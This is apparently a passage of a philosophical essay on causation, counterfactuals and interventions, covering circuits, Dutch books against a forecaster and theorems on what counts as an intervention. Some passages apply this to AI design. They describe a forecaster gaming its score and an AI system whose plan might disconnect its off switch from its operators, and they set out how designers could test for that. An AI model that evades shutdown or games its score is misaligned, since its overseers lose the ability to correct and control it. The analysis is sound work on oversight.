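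However, Norton does not accept the third premise in the form the argument needs. He thinks causal labels are useful when they mark processes that people can manipulate, and which processes those are is a matter of fact. High blood pressure counts as a cause of strokes because lowering it prevents strokes. Norton takes human intervention as basic, partly to avoid a circular definition of causes, and he sees no point in using the word "cause" where nobody can intervene, as with the currents of molten metal that produce the Earth's magnetic field. An agent can't affect those currents, so it holds them fixed whether or not they are called causes. On Norton's view, people choose how to use the word "cause", but they don't choose what effects an intervention has, and an agent's boundary seems to depend on those effects.

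### One resistor, two circuits

Ohm's law also provides a test of the third premise. A 1 kΩ resistor carries 1 mA at 1 V in each of two circuits. A supply holds the voltage at 1 V in the first circuit and the current at 1 mA in the second. An engineer would say that the voltage causes the current in the first circuit and that the current causes the voltage in the second, although the resistor and the readings are the same. A commenter, steve2152, concluded from this example that people's causal thinking is not rooted in physics. John Wentworth disagreed in *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* (2019), which he wrote as johnswentworth.

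Suppose an agent wants the resistor to give off as much heat as possible and is deciding whether to replace it with a 2 kΩ one. The heat is the voltage times the current.

| | Voltage supply | Current supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kΩ resistor | 1 V, 1 mA, 1 mW of heat | 1 V, 1 mA, 1 mW of heat |
| 2 kΩ resistor | 1 V, 0.5 mA, 0.5 mW of heat | 2 V, 1 mA, 2 mW of heat |

An agent that holds the voltage fixed expects the swap to halve the heat, so it leaves the resistor alone, while an agent that holds the current fixed expects the heat to double, so it makes the swap. Ohm's law is compatible with both expectations, but only one is correct in each circuit. Wentworth argues that it is a mistake to treat the resistor as the whole system. The supply determines what would happen after a swap, so the model should include it, and a model that does so settles which variable to hold fixed. The third premise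 therefore fails in this case, because the equation for the resistor is not the only relevant fact.

We can give this answer without deciding whether voltage causes current. FactorialCode, another commenter, would describe the circuit by a set of equations and treat any change as a change to that description. With a voltage supply, the equations are V = 1 and V = IR. Changing R from 1 kΩ to 2 kΩ gives a current of 0.5 mA, with no causal arrow between voltage and current. An agent choosing a resistor needs to know only how each quantity responds to its choice.

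The equations alone don't determine what would happen if the current were 2 mA. We could fit a 500 Ω resistor, which leaves the voltage at 1 V, or replace the voltage supply with a current supply set to 2 mA, which raises the voltage to 2 V. In each case we delete one equation and keep the other. The equations don't determine which to delete, but a person physically changing the circuit is doing one or the other. Much of the apparent freedom to choose what to hold fixed comes from asking about a change without specifying how it comes about.

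Wentworth grants that choosing which questions a model should answer is still mainly up to the modeller, but he points out that some groups of questions can be answered with the same information. In a circuit, a few summary numbers for each component are enough to answer any question about voltages and currents. Finding the mass of the components, or whether the number of protons in a wire is a multiple of three, would each require entirely different information.

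### "Can" is already a counterfactual

Wentworth had written that his claims about swapping resistors were about the world and not about anyone's model, because we can swap the resistor and see what happens. Daniel Kokotajlo objected to the word "can". He argued that unless someone makes the swap, the claim that they could and would get a certain reading is counterfactual, so Wentworth had supported counterfactuals with more counterfactuals. Wentworth agreed that this was basically right and that counterfactuals belong in the map (the agent's model) and not in the territory (the world). But he denied that this makes them very subjective, because a map has to match the territory to be useful, and a map that matches is useful for a wide range of goals.

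A commenter called Shmi wanted to drop counterfactuals. Shmi proposed that an agent ask what a similar circuit will do if the agent changes the resistor, rather than what the original circuit would have done. Wentworth replied that agents cannot manage without counterfactuals. For example, parents who are going to pay a kidnapper's ransom decide to pay because of what they believe would happen if they did not. Shmi answered that not paying is a possible future and therefore not a counterfactual. Wentworth responded that the parents are made of atoms and, for his purposes, deterministic. They will take only one of the options, so the others are counterfactual whether or not the parents know it.

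Kokotajlo's objection shows that Wentworth cannot get the answer from what actually happens, which is the same in both circuits until somebody changes something. But modellers still don't have the free choice of what to hold fixed that the argument from physics seemed to allow. An engineer who predicts 0.5 mW with a current supply will be wrong as soon as anyone makes the swap. Even if nobody does, the supply differs physically from a voltage supply, and engineers have tested many others like it.

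### Thermostats

A commenter called Ruby pointed out, however, that engineers usually build a current supply from a voltage supply and a controller, which measures the current and adjusts the voltage to keep the current constant. When someone fits the 2 kΩ resistor, the current starts to fall and the controller raises the voltage until the current is back at 1 mA. Voltage drives current in both circuits if the model includes this mechanism, but a coarser model of the second circuit takes the current as given, and the voltage depends on it.

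Wentworth thinks a thermostat raises the same issue more simply. The heating system contains a loop in which the thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the target and burns more or less fuel, which changes the temperature. A person in the room turns a dial, and the room gets warmer. Wentworth holds that a model with one arrow from the dial to the temperature is correct, even though it looks nothing like the loop. A model in which the later warmth causes the person to turn the dial is wrong, and so is a model with no connection between the two. He describes feedback controllers as devices that make a system behave as if it had a different causal structure. Another commenter, ryan_b, preferred to say that the structure stays the same and the coarse model compresses it.

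Whichever description is better, the controller affects what an agent should hold fixed. Suppose someone in a heated room is deciding whether to open a window. If the thermostat is off, opening the window cools the room. If it is on, the temperature dips and recovers, so half an hour later it is nearly the same either way, though opening the window raises the fuel bill. When it is on, the thermostat does in fact hold the later temperature fixed. With the thermostat off, someone who treated the temperature as fixed would wrongly expect the room to stay warm with the window open.

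A single choice of which variable to hold fixed may not be right over a system's whole operating range. A current supply set to 1 mA that can deliver at most 5 V holds the current constant only for resistances up to 5 kΩ. Above that, the voltage stays at 5 V and the current varies with the resistance. A 10 kΩ resistor, for example, would need 10 V to carry 1 mA, so it gets 5 V and carries 0.5 mA. The right variable to hold fixed is therefore current below 5 kΩ and voltage above it.

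Wentworth noticed that in every case he knew of where the coarse causal structure differed from the detailed one, the system contained either a feedback controller or some model of itself. He speculated that reversing an arrow might always require something of this kind. If he is right, the different cuts that one system supports at different levels of detail have a physical explanation and are not just a matter of taste.

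### Subjective, but constrained

Demski's view is similar to the one Wentworth ended up with. Counterfactuals belong to the agent, but as with probabilities, the agent can't fill them in however it likes. Two reasonable people may disagree about the chance of rain. But someone who gives both rain and no rain a 60 per cent chance will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so this person is certain to lose 20 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and many of them count being open to one as a sign of irrational beliefs.

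MIRI (2021), the research institute where Demski worked, quoted him as having felt for about a year that the problem of counterfactuals was "mostly settled", apart from some mathematics. His proposed constraint is that an agent's expectations about what would happen if it took an action should match its expectations given that it does take it. If U is how well things go and a is the action,

E(U | do(a)) = E(U | a).

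The constraint applies to an agent's own options just before it decides. It does not remove the general difference between observing a variable and setting it. In *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* (2022), tailcalled separates decisions from other variables in the same way, but is not sure that the two expectations have to match even for decisions.

### A bet against the forecaster

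Demski argues for the constraint with a Dutch book. He gave a first version in *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019) and a more careful one in October 2020. The Dutch book works against any agent whose two expectations differ for an action it might take.

Suppose the forecaster whose announcement p gives an event the probability q = 0.1 + 0.6p has learned from experience that the event happens one time in ten when it announces 0. While choosing an announcement, however, it treats q as fixed at 0.25 whatever it announces. Its expected penalty for announcing 0 is then 0.10 based on its experience and 0.25 based on the fixed q. Suppose also that each point of penalty costs it $1,000, so that bets of a few cents will not affect what it announces, and that it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance it will announce 0.

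1. Before the forecaster chooses, a bookmaker offers it a ticket for 2 cents. The ticket is void unless the forecaster announces 0. If it does announce 0, the holder receives 25 cents if the event fails to happen and pays 75 cents if it happens.
2. The forecaster works out what the ticket is worth given an announcement of 0: 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 75 = 15 cents. The chance of that announcement is 20 per cent, so the ticket is worth 3 cents, and the forecaster buys it.
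3. While the forecaster is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for 1 cent. The forecaster now takes q to be 0.25. If it were to announce 0, the ticket would be worth 0.75 × 25 − 0.25 × 75 = 0. If it were to announce anything else, the ticket would be void. Selling looks better by 1 cent in either case, so it sells.
4. The forecaster has paid 2 cents and received 1. It has lost a cent whatever it announces and whether or not the event happens.

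The bookmaker needs to know only the forecaster's two expectations and the probability that it will announce 0, all of which the forecaster also knows. The forecaster learns nothing between buying and selling that could justify changing its mind. Even if it did, it could have foreseen that it would want to sell the ticket no matter what it learned, so it should not have bought the ticket.

The argument does not apply to a forecaster that believes q is 0.25 whatever it announces. This forecaster expects a penalty of 0.25 both if it were to announce 0 and given that it does announce 0. The penalty would actually be 0.10, so its beliefs are false. But they are coherent, and it never buys the ticket because it thinks the ticket is worthless from the start.

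A forecaster may instead know about its influence but leave it out of the comparison. Its two expectations then agree, since it correctly expects a penalty of 0.10 from announcing 0. The bookmaker's ability to exploit it depends on how widely its designer drew the boundary. If the forecaster also holds q at 0.25 when it values side bets, it sells the ticket and loses a cent. If the boundary covers only its score, it expects the ticket to be worth 15 cents if it announces 0, so it would not sell the ticket while making that announcement. Demski's constraint therefore limits what an agent can coherently believe about its influence, but a designer can still have the agent disregard some of that influence. The agent may lose money if the boundary extends to everything it values.

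### Does the agent know what it will do?

The ticket has a value in advance only because the forecaster might announce 0. But a forecaster that holds q at 0.25 prefers to announce 0.25, so it is unclear why it should give any other announcement a nonzero probability. Alex Mennen made this point in a critique that MIRI highlighted for its readers.

Suppose the designers make the forecaster announce 0 at random one time in five, so that it can learn. The forecaster then decides to announce 0.25 and sell the ticket. Four times in five, the decision takes effect and the forecaster sells a ticket that is void anyway. Otherwise, the random announcement overrides the decision, and the forecaster keeps a ticket worth 15 cents. On average it gains 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 15 − 2 = 1.8 cents, so this is not a Dutch book. Mennen also considered an agent that is unsure of its action because it expects to learn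 something before acting. Its expectations may change between the two offers, so the bookmaker has to specify which expectations the ticket refers to. On one reading the agent has no reason to sell, and on the other it has no reason to buy.

Demski accepted that the argument does not apply to an agent that knows what it will do. This is a substantial concession, as Newcomb's problem shows. An agent that is certain it will take both boxes puts the chance of the million at 1 per cent, so taking both is worth $11,000 by either causal or evidential reasoning. The two disagree only about taking one box, which is worth $10,000 by causal reasoning and $990,000 by evidential reasoning. Because the agent is sure it won't take one box, a ticket that depends on its doing so is worthless to it.

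Demski defended the argument by saying that real agents are often unsure what they will do, even if their reasoning is deterministic, because they have not finished reasoning. He also treats causal decision theory as advice for any agent, including one that sometimes acts at random. If the advice to such an agent is to sell its ticket whichever action it takes, he counts that against the theory even if no agent loses money. Given Mennen's cases, it seems to me that Demski's constraint still applies to an agent that is really undecided, but much less widely than the ban on assigning 60 per cent probability to both rain and no rain.

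Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a single choice on which an agent that follows causal decision theory loses money on average, and then extend the case to a Dutch book over time. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, doubts that comparisons of average winnings show much, since for almost any two theories there are cases in which one does better than the other. He describes a case with several successive choices in which evidential decision theory predictably does worse than causal decision theory. A Dutch book guarantees a loss, which is a more serious objection than low average winnings, but Demski was unsure in his first version how much weight a Dutch book should carry.

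### Choosing counterfactuals for a purpose

Many sets of counterfactuals are coherent, so we need another criterion to choose among them. Chris Leong proposes that people construct counterfactuals for a purpose, and that we should ask what we want them for. The reason to adopt certain counterfactuals is that agents that use them do better across a range of situations than agents that use others.

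An example of Eagle's shows how a purpose can select what to hold fixed. A college has two departments and two rounds of admissions:

| | English | Spanish | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-year round | 0 of 15 admitted | 5 of 25 admitted | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |
| Main round | 6 of 135 admitted | 10 of 25 admitted | 16 of 160 (10%) |

Mid-year applicants do better overall than main-round applicants but worse within each department. Their overall rate is higher only because most of them apply to Spanish, which is easier to get into. So a main-round applicant would have had a better chance mid-year if we let the department vary with the round, but a worse one if we hold the department fixed. Eagle thinks that both claims can be true in the right context, but that only the second explains anything about admissions. The second is also the useful one for an applicant who has settled on English and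 is choosing a round, because applying mid-year will not move the application to Spanish.

A purpose can also yield a general rule. In *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, Fernandes evaluates a counterfactual by rewinding the universe to a time when the supposed event still had a reasonable probability, and then asking how probable the outcome is given that event. She defends this rule by appealing to the purpose of counterfactuals, which is to help us reason about probabilities in hypothetical situations. That purpose is human, but the system's dynamics, not the speaker, determine how far back to rewind.

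### The circularity worry

Leong sees a difficulty in his own proposal. In *$1000 USD prize* (2022), which announced an essay contest on the subject, he rejects David Lewis's view that other possible worlds are as real as ours, and concludes that counterfactuals must be at least partly a human construction. They might be an unavoidable part of how people think, in which case we can only study them from the inside. Or they might be a tool that we could have made differently, in which case we justify them by their usefulness. But judging their usefulness already involves counterfactual reasoning, because we imagine adopting different sets of counterfactuals and the circumstances in which we might use them.

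Leong considers the reply that a concept can be needed for its own justification and still make sense independently. He answers that someone without the concept could manipulate the symbols but not understand what they were doing. Even the instruction "if you receive this string, produce that one" relies on the concept. He does not think this circularity is fatal, because he suspects that all justification is eventually circular. One commenter agreed, and saw only the familiar problem that any standard for knowledge needs some knowledge to support it.

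The circle matters in practice to someone designing a boundary. Suppose a regulator wants few bank runs. The forecaster that games its score by always forecasting 0 looks better than the accurate one, because runs happen 10 per cent of the time instead of 25. But this comparison holds the public's reaction fixed. If people noticed that the forecast was always 0, they might stop listening, and runs might then happen 30 per cent of the time, in which case the regulator would prefer the accurate forecaster. So the regulator needs a boundary of its own before it can choose the forecaster's boundary by its purpose. Facts about how people respond can correct the regulator's boundary, which makes the circle less worrying than it would be if the regulator had only purposes to go on.

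tailcalled, whose reply won Leong's prize, tries to break the circle with evolution. Evolution doesn't imagine alternatives. It produces many organisms with slightly different genes, and those that reason causally leave more descendants. This describes what happened and does not rely on anyone's counterfactuals. tailcalled also sketches a proof about two programs that behave alike, except that one follows causal decision theory in more of its decisions. That program does better on average, provided that a program affects the world only through its outputs, has unlimited computing power and is judged by its consequences.

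Martín Soto objected that deciding whether one decision theory outperforms another already requires a decision theory. tailcalled had admitted that some circularity might return, and that none of the three conditions is realistic. The first condition excludes Newcomb's problem and an AI system whose operators read its code before deciding whether to shut it down. The evolutionary story seems sound as an explanation of why people have counterfactuals at all, but it is less helpful for choosing which ones to build into a new kind of agent, whose circumstances may differ from those of our ancestors.

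### Useful fictions

Eagle once held, like Huw Price, that causal relations are real from the perspective of a deciding agent. He now prefers to treat causal models as useful fictions, though a fiction in this sense need not be false. Physics is complete without causal relations, so nobody has to believe in them, but people who gave them up could no longer distinguish strategies that work from those that don't. Eagle therefore recommends accepting a causal model as a guide to action without believing everything in it. He compares this to Bas van Fraassen's view of science, on which a physicist may work with a theory of electrons because it fits the observations, without taking a position on whether electrons exist.

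Designers want a similar attitude from a system with an off switch, which would act as if the switch were fixed without believing that it is. But Eagle's fictions have to identify effective strategies. A model that treats mosquito nets as useless fails that standard, and so does a model in which disabling the switch achieves nothing, because disabling it is the effective strategy for the goal of the system in the earlier example. Designers who want the system to use that model therefore have to appeal to a goal of their own.

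## Whether experiments can show which variable an action changed

If a causal model has to identify effective strategies, experiments ought to expose a bad model. But an experiment can decide between two choices of what to hold fixed only if the experimenter already knows which variable the action changed. For example, an engineer who holds the wrong quantity fixed in a model of a circuit can discover the mistake by fitting a different resistor, as long as the swap doesn't also change the supply. If the engineer also knocked the supply's dial, the new reading would not show which quantity to hold fixed.

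### The circularity

An intervention on X doesn't change the rules for any other variable, so it affects the others only through X. In an example from *Causality in the human niche* (2025), turning on a garden hose wets the ground but doesn't change how rain wets it.

To find out whether X causes Y, an experimenter intervenes on X and looks for a change in Y. The change is evidence that X causes Y only if the action did not affect Y except through X, and whether it did is itself a causal question. For example, a doctor who gives patients a pill changes the amount of the drug in their blood, but also changes what they expect. Researchers give other patients a dummy pill because they already believe that expectations can affect recovery, so their test of the drug relies on an earlier causal belief.

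Philosophers who explain causation through interventions mostly accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a causal process that comes from outside the system in an appropriate way. It classes the recent theories as non-reductionist, meaning that they don't try to define causation in non-causal terms. That may be fine for explaining what "cause" means, but it is more of a problem for testing causal claims. The doctor can know that pills raise expectations without knowing whether the drug works, so the test is not circular. But if the doctor's knowledge about expectations comes from earlier experiments, the same question arises about those experiments.

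### Omar and Sofia

A dialogue by Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, shows how the circle can protect a model from every test. Omar has measured two normally distributed quantities, A and B. Both have mean 0, A has variance 1, B has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. He is sure that nothing else influences both of them, but he doesn't know which causes the other. Two models fit his data perfectly:

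- A causes B. A varies with variance 1, and B equals A plus independent noise of variance 1.
- B causes A. B varies with variance 2, and A equals half of B plus independent noise of variance 0.5.

Sofia is sure that A causes B, and tells Omar to check by setting B to 5. If she is right, A will keep its mean of 0 and its variance of 1. If B causes A, A should have a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5.

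Omar does something, and now A has mean 2 and variance 4 while B has mean 0 and variance 7. Sofia points out that B is not 5. He tries something else, which makes B always 5 but also makes A always 1. Sofia tells him that he has intervened on A as well. After another attempt, B is always 5 and A has mean 0 and variance 1, and Sofia says this is what she predicted.

She accepts an action as the right intervention only when the result matches her model. Someone who thinks that B causes A could do the same. They would tell Omar that his last attempt set B to 5 but also disconnected A from B, and would send him back to the laboratory until A had a mean of 2.5. Each would end up with an experiment that seems to confirm their own model.

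It is hard to say what Sofia should have predicted. She could have predicted that A keeps its usual distribution whenever Omar does something that makes B always 5. The attempt in which A was always 1 would refute that prediction, even if A really does cause B. She could instead have predicted that A keeps its usual distribution whenever Omar makes B always 5 without changing the distribution of A. That is true whether A causes B or B causes A, so no experiment could count against it.

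### Actions and interventions

Jørgensen and colleagues trace the trouble to the word "intervention", which people use both for an operation on a model and for something done in the world. Their framework keeps these apart. It has four parts:

- a set of actions in the world, each of which produces some distribution of measurements (one of the actions is just to observe)
- a representation, which computes the variables of interest from the measurements
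- a causal model of those variables
- an interpretation, which states for each action which of the model's interventions it counts as, if any.

A model fits the observational data if it gives the right distribution when people only observe. It is valid under an interpretation if every action that the interpretation counts as one of the model's interventions has the result the model predicts for that intervention.

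The framework assumes nothing about how the world produces its distributions. Under this framework, describing them doesn't count in a model's favour, because it is easy to do. As long as every action changes the distribution of the variables somehow, a modeller can put the variables in any order, draw an arrow from each to all the later ones, and reproduce the result of each action with an intervention, if necessary one that replaces the rule for every variable at once.

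Sofia's interpretation counts an action as an intervention exactly when the action's result matches the model's prediction for that intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues call this interpretation circular. No prediction can fail under it, so every model that fits the observational data is valid, including both of Omar's. Observers then learn nothing about the arrows by experimenting.

### The impossibility theorem

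The obvious remedy is to find a better interpretation. Jørgensen and colleagues list requirements that one might expect it to meet:

- D1: if an action has exactly the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- D2: an action does not count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- D3: whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions the modeller has listed.
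- D4: an action that makes variables depend on each other in a way the model's arrows rule out does not count as any intervention.

All four look harmless, but the only interpretation that meets them all is the circular one. (The theorem leaves aside actions that do not change the distribution of the variables, since data cannot distinguish these from observing.)

Suppose an interpretation meets all four requirements and counts some action as an intervention d. By D4, the action's result is compatible with the model's arrows. Any such result is the predicted result of some intervention b, because a modeller may replace the rules for all the variables together. If we add b to the list of interventions, the action counts as b by D1 and still counts as d by D3. By D2, the model must predict the same result for b and d. It predicts the actual result for b, so its prediction for d is correct too.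 An action can therefore count only as interventions whose results the model predicts correctly.

Sofia's objection to the attempt in which A was always 1 follows the same steps. The result matches "set A to 1 and B to 5" exactly, so the action counts as that. Her model predicts something different for "set B to 5", so the action can't also count as that. She may be arguing in good faith, since the objection follows from requirements most people would accept.

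### Ways out

An interpretation that allows experiments to refute models has to give up at least one requirement. Jørgensen and colleagues construct several.

| What counts as an intervention | Gives up | What can refute a model |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect interventions only | D1 | An action that sets one variable outright and alters how another depends on its causes |
| One variable at a time | D2 | An action that changes the rules for several variables |
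| The simplest action of its kind | D1, D2 | A simplest action whose result differs from the prediction |
| The nearest item on the modeller's list | D3 | An action whose exact match is missing from the list |
| Actions that create new dependences too | D4 | An action that links variables with no arrow between them |

The last two interpretations are not much help here. Under the one that gives up only D3, an action that sets two unrelated variables to 0 counts as "set the first to 0" if the list contains only that entry, and the action then refutes the model. Adding "set both to 0" to the list prevents the refutation. Jørgensen and colleagues do not expect anyone to use this interpretation, and include it to show that D3 is independent of the other requirements. Under the one that gives up only D4, no model with an arrow between each pair of variables can be refuted, and both of Omar's models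 are of this kind.

A perfect intervention makes a variable independent of its usual direct causes. If only perfect interventions count, a variable that still depends on its direct causes is treated as left alone, even if the dependence has changed. In Omar's attempt with means of 2 and 0, B still depends on A. Under Sofia's model, he therefore set only A, and B should have mean 2. But B has mean 0, so her model is wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues refute a model of total cholesterol and heart disease in a similar way.

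Under the one-variable interpretation, an action that makes B always 5 counts as setting B to 5, no matter what else it does. The attempt in which A was always 1 therefore counts as setting B, setting A, and setting both, although the model predicts different results for each.

Applying these definitions to Omar's attempts, and letting the models cover every intervention, gives the following verdicts.

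| Result of Omar's action | Refuted under the circular interpretation | Refuted if only perfect interventions count | Refuted one variable at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has mean 2, B has mean 0 | neither model | both | both |
| A always 1, B always 5 | neither | neither | both |
| A as before, B always 5 | neither | neither | "B causes A" |

Sofia gets the verdict she wanted in only one case, and only if Omar forgets his other attempts. A single clumsy action can rule out both models, including the one that she and the dialogue treat as correct. Under the one-variable interpretation, a model is guaranteed to be valid if every action available to anyone changes one variable's rule at a time, which is a strong assumption.

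The one-variable interpretation can even reverse an arrow. Suppose Z₁ is a fair coin toss, and Z₂ is 1 with probability 0.6 if Z₁ is 1 and with probability 0.4 if Z₁ is 0. The only way to set Z₂ to 1 is with a device that also makes Z₁ equal 1 with probability 0.6. Anyone who thinks Z₂ causes Z₁ will take this for an ordinary intervention on Z₂ that had exactly the predicted effect. Jørgensen and colleagues give four such actions, two for each variable, that together make the reversed model valid and refute the original. The actions have to be finely tuned, and some researchers have proposed that a lack of such tuning is part of what makes a model causal.

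### The simplest way to do something

The simplest-action interpretation is closest to what people ordinarily mean. Suppose a sedentary person wants to know how smoking a pack of cigarettes over a week would affect their heart. Researchers pay similar people to smoke a pack, but some also start exercising hard to compensate. The changes in those participants' hearts then reflect the combined effect of smoking and exercise.

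Telling the participants to keep everything else fixed wouldn't work, because they will take smoking breaks and carry lighters. The researchers also wouldn't want them to keep everything else fixed, because that would include the condition of their hearts. A better objection seems to be that smoking and exercising is not the simplest way to take up smoking. On this view, an action counts as an intervention only if no simpler action would also pass the one-variable test for the same intervention. If leaving A alone is simpler than forcing it to 1, then only Omar's last attempt counts as setting B to 5, and Sofia wins.

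This requires a measure of simplicity, and the result depends on which measure is used. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, someone can walk to any of six positions, with 1, 2 and 3 on the left and 4, 5 and 6 on the right. The odd positions have a payoff of +1 and the even ones −1. A modeller who records only the side and the payoff concludes that going left gives +1 with probability 2/3.

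If the simplest way to go left is the least specific one, the walker picks one of the three left positions at random, and the model is right. If the simplest way is the shortest, the walker always goes to position 2, which is two steps away, rather than position 1 or 3, which are three steps away. The walker then always gets −1, so the model is wrong. The positions and payments are the same in both cases. Jørgensen and colleagues add that the measure of simplicity has to come from outside the model. Measuring simplicity by the number of variables that the model counts as changed would be circular.

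### Refutation relative to an interpretation

Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that experiments can refute a causal model only relative to an assumed interpretation. When a prediction fails, either the model or the interpretation may be wrong, and the failure alone does not show which.

In established sciences this rarely causes trouble, because protocols, background knowledge and convention restrict what counts as carrying out an intervention. Surgeons perform cataract operations at different hours and with slightly different equipment, but nobody thinks these are different interventions. Other fields may lack such agreement. For example, developers can try to make a language model more honest by training it on people's ratings of its answers, or on its own criticisms of them against written principles. Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that any shared intuition settles whether these are the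 same intervention on honesty. They also see a problem when a language model proposes an experiment and a human scientist carries it out, because the two may not share an unspoken understanding of what changing only B means.

This seems to do only limited damage to experiments. Sofia's mistake was to decide what counted as setting B after she had seen the results. If she and Omar had agreed beforehand that turning a particular dial counted, the results could have gone against her. She could still have blamed the dial, but only by going back on that agreement. Agreeing on an interpretation makes a test possible, but the test doesn't establish that the interpretation is correct.

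### Opening the box

Another way to settle what an action changed is to look at how it works. In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) imagine a box with a row of voltage dials and a knob under each one. We want to know whether the third knob acts directly on the third voltage alone. If we can only turn knobs and read dials, we have to check that the knob changes nothing except the third voltage and whatever is downstream of it. But to know what is downstream, we need the causal model that we hoped to discover by turning the knobs.

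We could open the box and trace the wires from the knobs to the voltages, but the same method would show which wires run between the voltages, so we can learn both or neither. Many variables also have no wires to trace. A government can raise gross national product in many ways, and nobody can inspect the economy as they would the box to see which of those ways affect it directly.

Using a more detailed model raises a similar problem. Researchers often define an intervention on a coarse variable by the detailed interventions that would bring it about. Jørgensen and colleagues object that someone then has to say which actions count as the detailed interventions, which seems to require a still more detailed model, and so on without end. They make an exception for artificial neural networks, because a network is a computation with a known structure. A programmer who overwrites a neuron's activation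 knows what has changed from having the program, not from experiments on its outputs.

One could also ignore the inside of the box and treat the knobs as the only things anyone intervenes on. This resembles Heckerman and Shachter's fixed sets, which depend only on how variables respond to decisions. Janzing and Garrido Mejia find this approach clean but unsatisfying, because it leaves unexplained how the voltages affect each other.

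### Elementary actions

Their own proposal begins with a set of actions that they call elementary, and defines the causal structure so that each elementary action changes the rule for only one variable. X causes Y if every elementary action changes either the distribution of X or how Y depends on X, but not both. The usual approach goes in the opposite direction, using the causal structure to work out which actions are interventions.

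They illustrate this with a real experiment. A child puts a ball on a sloping track, and two light barriers at the bottom measure its speed. An older child tends to start the ball higher up, which changes the distribution of heights but not how speed depends on height. Moving the barriers further along, where the ball has slowed down, changes how speed depends on height but not the distribution of heights. To change the distribution of speeds without changing how height depends on speed, someone would have to replace the child and also move the barriers, adjusting each change to suit the other, so height causes speed.

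Once we have settled which actions are elementary, we can use data to choose between Omar's models. Suppose a knob raises the mean of A from 0 to 1, and the mean of B rises to 1 as well, with the variances and covariance unchanged. If A causes B, the knob changed only the rule for A. If B causes A, the knob changed the rule for B and also changed the rule for A from "half of B plus noise" to "half of B, plus a half, plus noise". So if the knob is elementary, A causes B. Janzing and Garrido Mejia prove a general version for variables with finitely many values. Under mild conditions, an action that changes the distribution of X but not the dependence of Y on X will change both the distribution of Y and the dependence of X on Y, so it would not be elementary if Y caused X.

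Someone who insists that B causes A can still reply that the knob changes two things at once, so the dispute about causal arrows becomes a dispute about what the knob changes.

### Whether this removes the choice

Janzing and Garrido Mejia acknowledge how much depends on the elementary set. In one example, an urn contains 5 red and 5 blue balls. A player may swap a red ball for a blue one or the reverse, and may add or remove red balls. A swap changes both numbers but keeps their sum at 10, so it preserves the rule "red = 10 − blue". Adding a red ball changes the rule to "red = 11 − blue" but doesn't change the number of blue balls. By their definition, the number of blue balls therefore causes the number of red ones.

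But if the player could add and remove blue balls instead of red ones, the arrow would point the other way. A swap is symmetric between the two colours, and it counts as an intervention on blue only because of the other actions available to the player. Janzing and Garrido Mejia concede that this may seem worrying, but they see no way to avoid it when examining the mechanism does not settle the question.

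People with different powers can therefore draw different causal arrows for the same system. We can picture another of Janzing and Garrido Mejia's examples as two towns, the first where prices drive wages and the second where wages drive prices. An official with influence only in the first town finds that the average price across both towns affects the average wage, and an official with influence only in the second finds the reverse. In the published version of their paper, *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions* (2024), they conclude that causal relations among such variables are not an internal property of the links between them, but are defined by the interface between the system and an outside agent.

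Even when the available actions are fixed, the direction of causation can depend on other facts. Suppose 10 rabbits in a hutch have more food than they want and eat 100 grams each. Adding 2 rabbits raises the total eaten from 1,000 to 1,200 grams and leaves the amount per rabbit unchanged, while a drug that increases their appetite raises both. So the amount per rabbit causes the total. If there are only 600 grams of food, adding 2 rabbits leaves the total at 600 but cuts the amount per rabbit from 60 grams to 50, while providing more food raises both. In this case the total causes the amount per rabbit, even though the keeper has the same options as before.

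Janzing and Garrido Mejia leave the question of what makes an action elementary outside their framework. They do show that the notion still applies after some changes to the boundary between the system and whoever acts on it. If an action changes one rule in a large model, it changes at most one rule in a smaller model that omits some variables, provided no omitted variable is a common cause of two that remain. In a chain from X₁ to X₂ to X₃, for example, an action on X₂ becomes an action on X₃ when X₂ is omitted. This result is useful for checking a proposed set of elementary actions, but it does not provide one. Janzing and Garrido Mejia also suggest that physics might eventually help define elementary actions, since researchers in quantum computing already call an operation elementary when a known physical interaction carries it out.

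The proposal seems to move the free choice to a better place without removing it. Which actions an agent can take, and how much effort they need, are matters of fact in a way that Sofia's verdicts were not. Replacing a child and moving a light barrier are clearly two actions. But an easy action can affect more than one mechanism. One press of a button can do a dozen things, and someone who calls the press elementary has to choose variables and arrows to suit it. Realists hope to do better by looking for facts that don't depend on the agent, as Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, does with the statistical independence of a system's outside inputs.

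### What follows for held-fixed variables

We cannot tell from data alone whether an action left the other variables untouched. In Omar's last attempt, the clearest case, B was always 5 and A had its usual mean and variance. These measurements are consistent with either causal direction. If A causes B, Omar left A alone. If B causes A, he disconnected A from B and gave it values of his own, which happened to have the usual distribution.

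An off switch could present the same difficulty. Suppose operators stop an AI system in 30 per cent of its runs, and it still stops in 30 per cent after adopting a new plan. The plan may not affect the switch, or it may disconnect the switch from the operators and connect it to a random timer. Recording which runs the operators want to stop would expose the timer, because the stops would no longer match their wishes. If the stops do match, the plan might still have changed which runs the operators want to stop. Each variable the designers record rules out some possibilities, but they then have to ask whether the plan affected that variable too.

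Experiments are better at showing that a variable is not fixed. If the designers choose between the old plan and the new one at random, and the system stops in 30 per cent of runs under the old plan but only 10 per cent under the new one, then the choice of plan influences the switch, so the switch does not belong in the fixed set. To conclude this, the designers need to know that the random choice affected the switch only through the plan, but not which variable the plan acts on directly.

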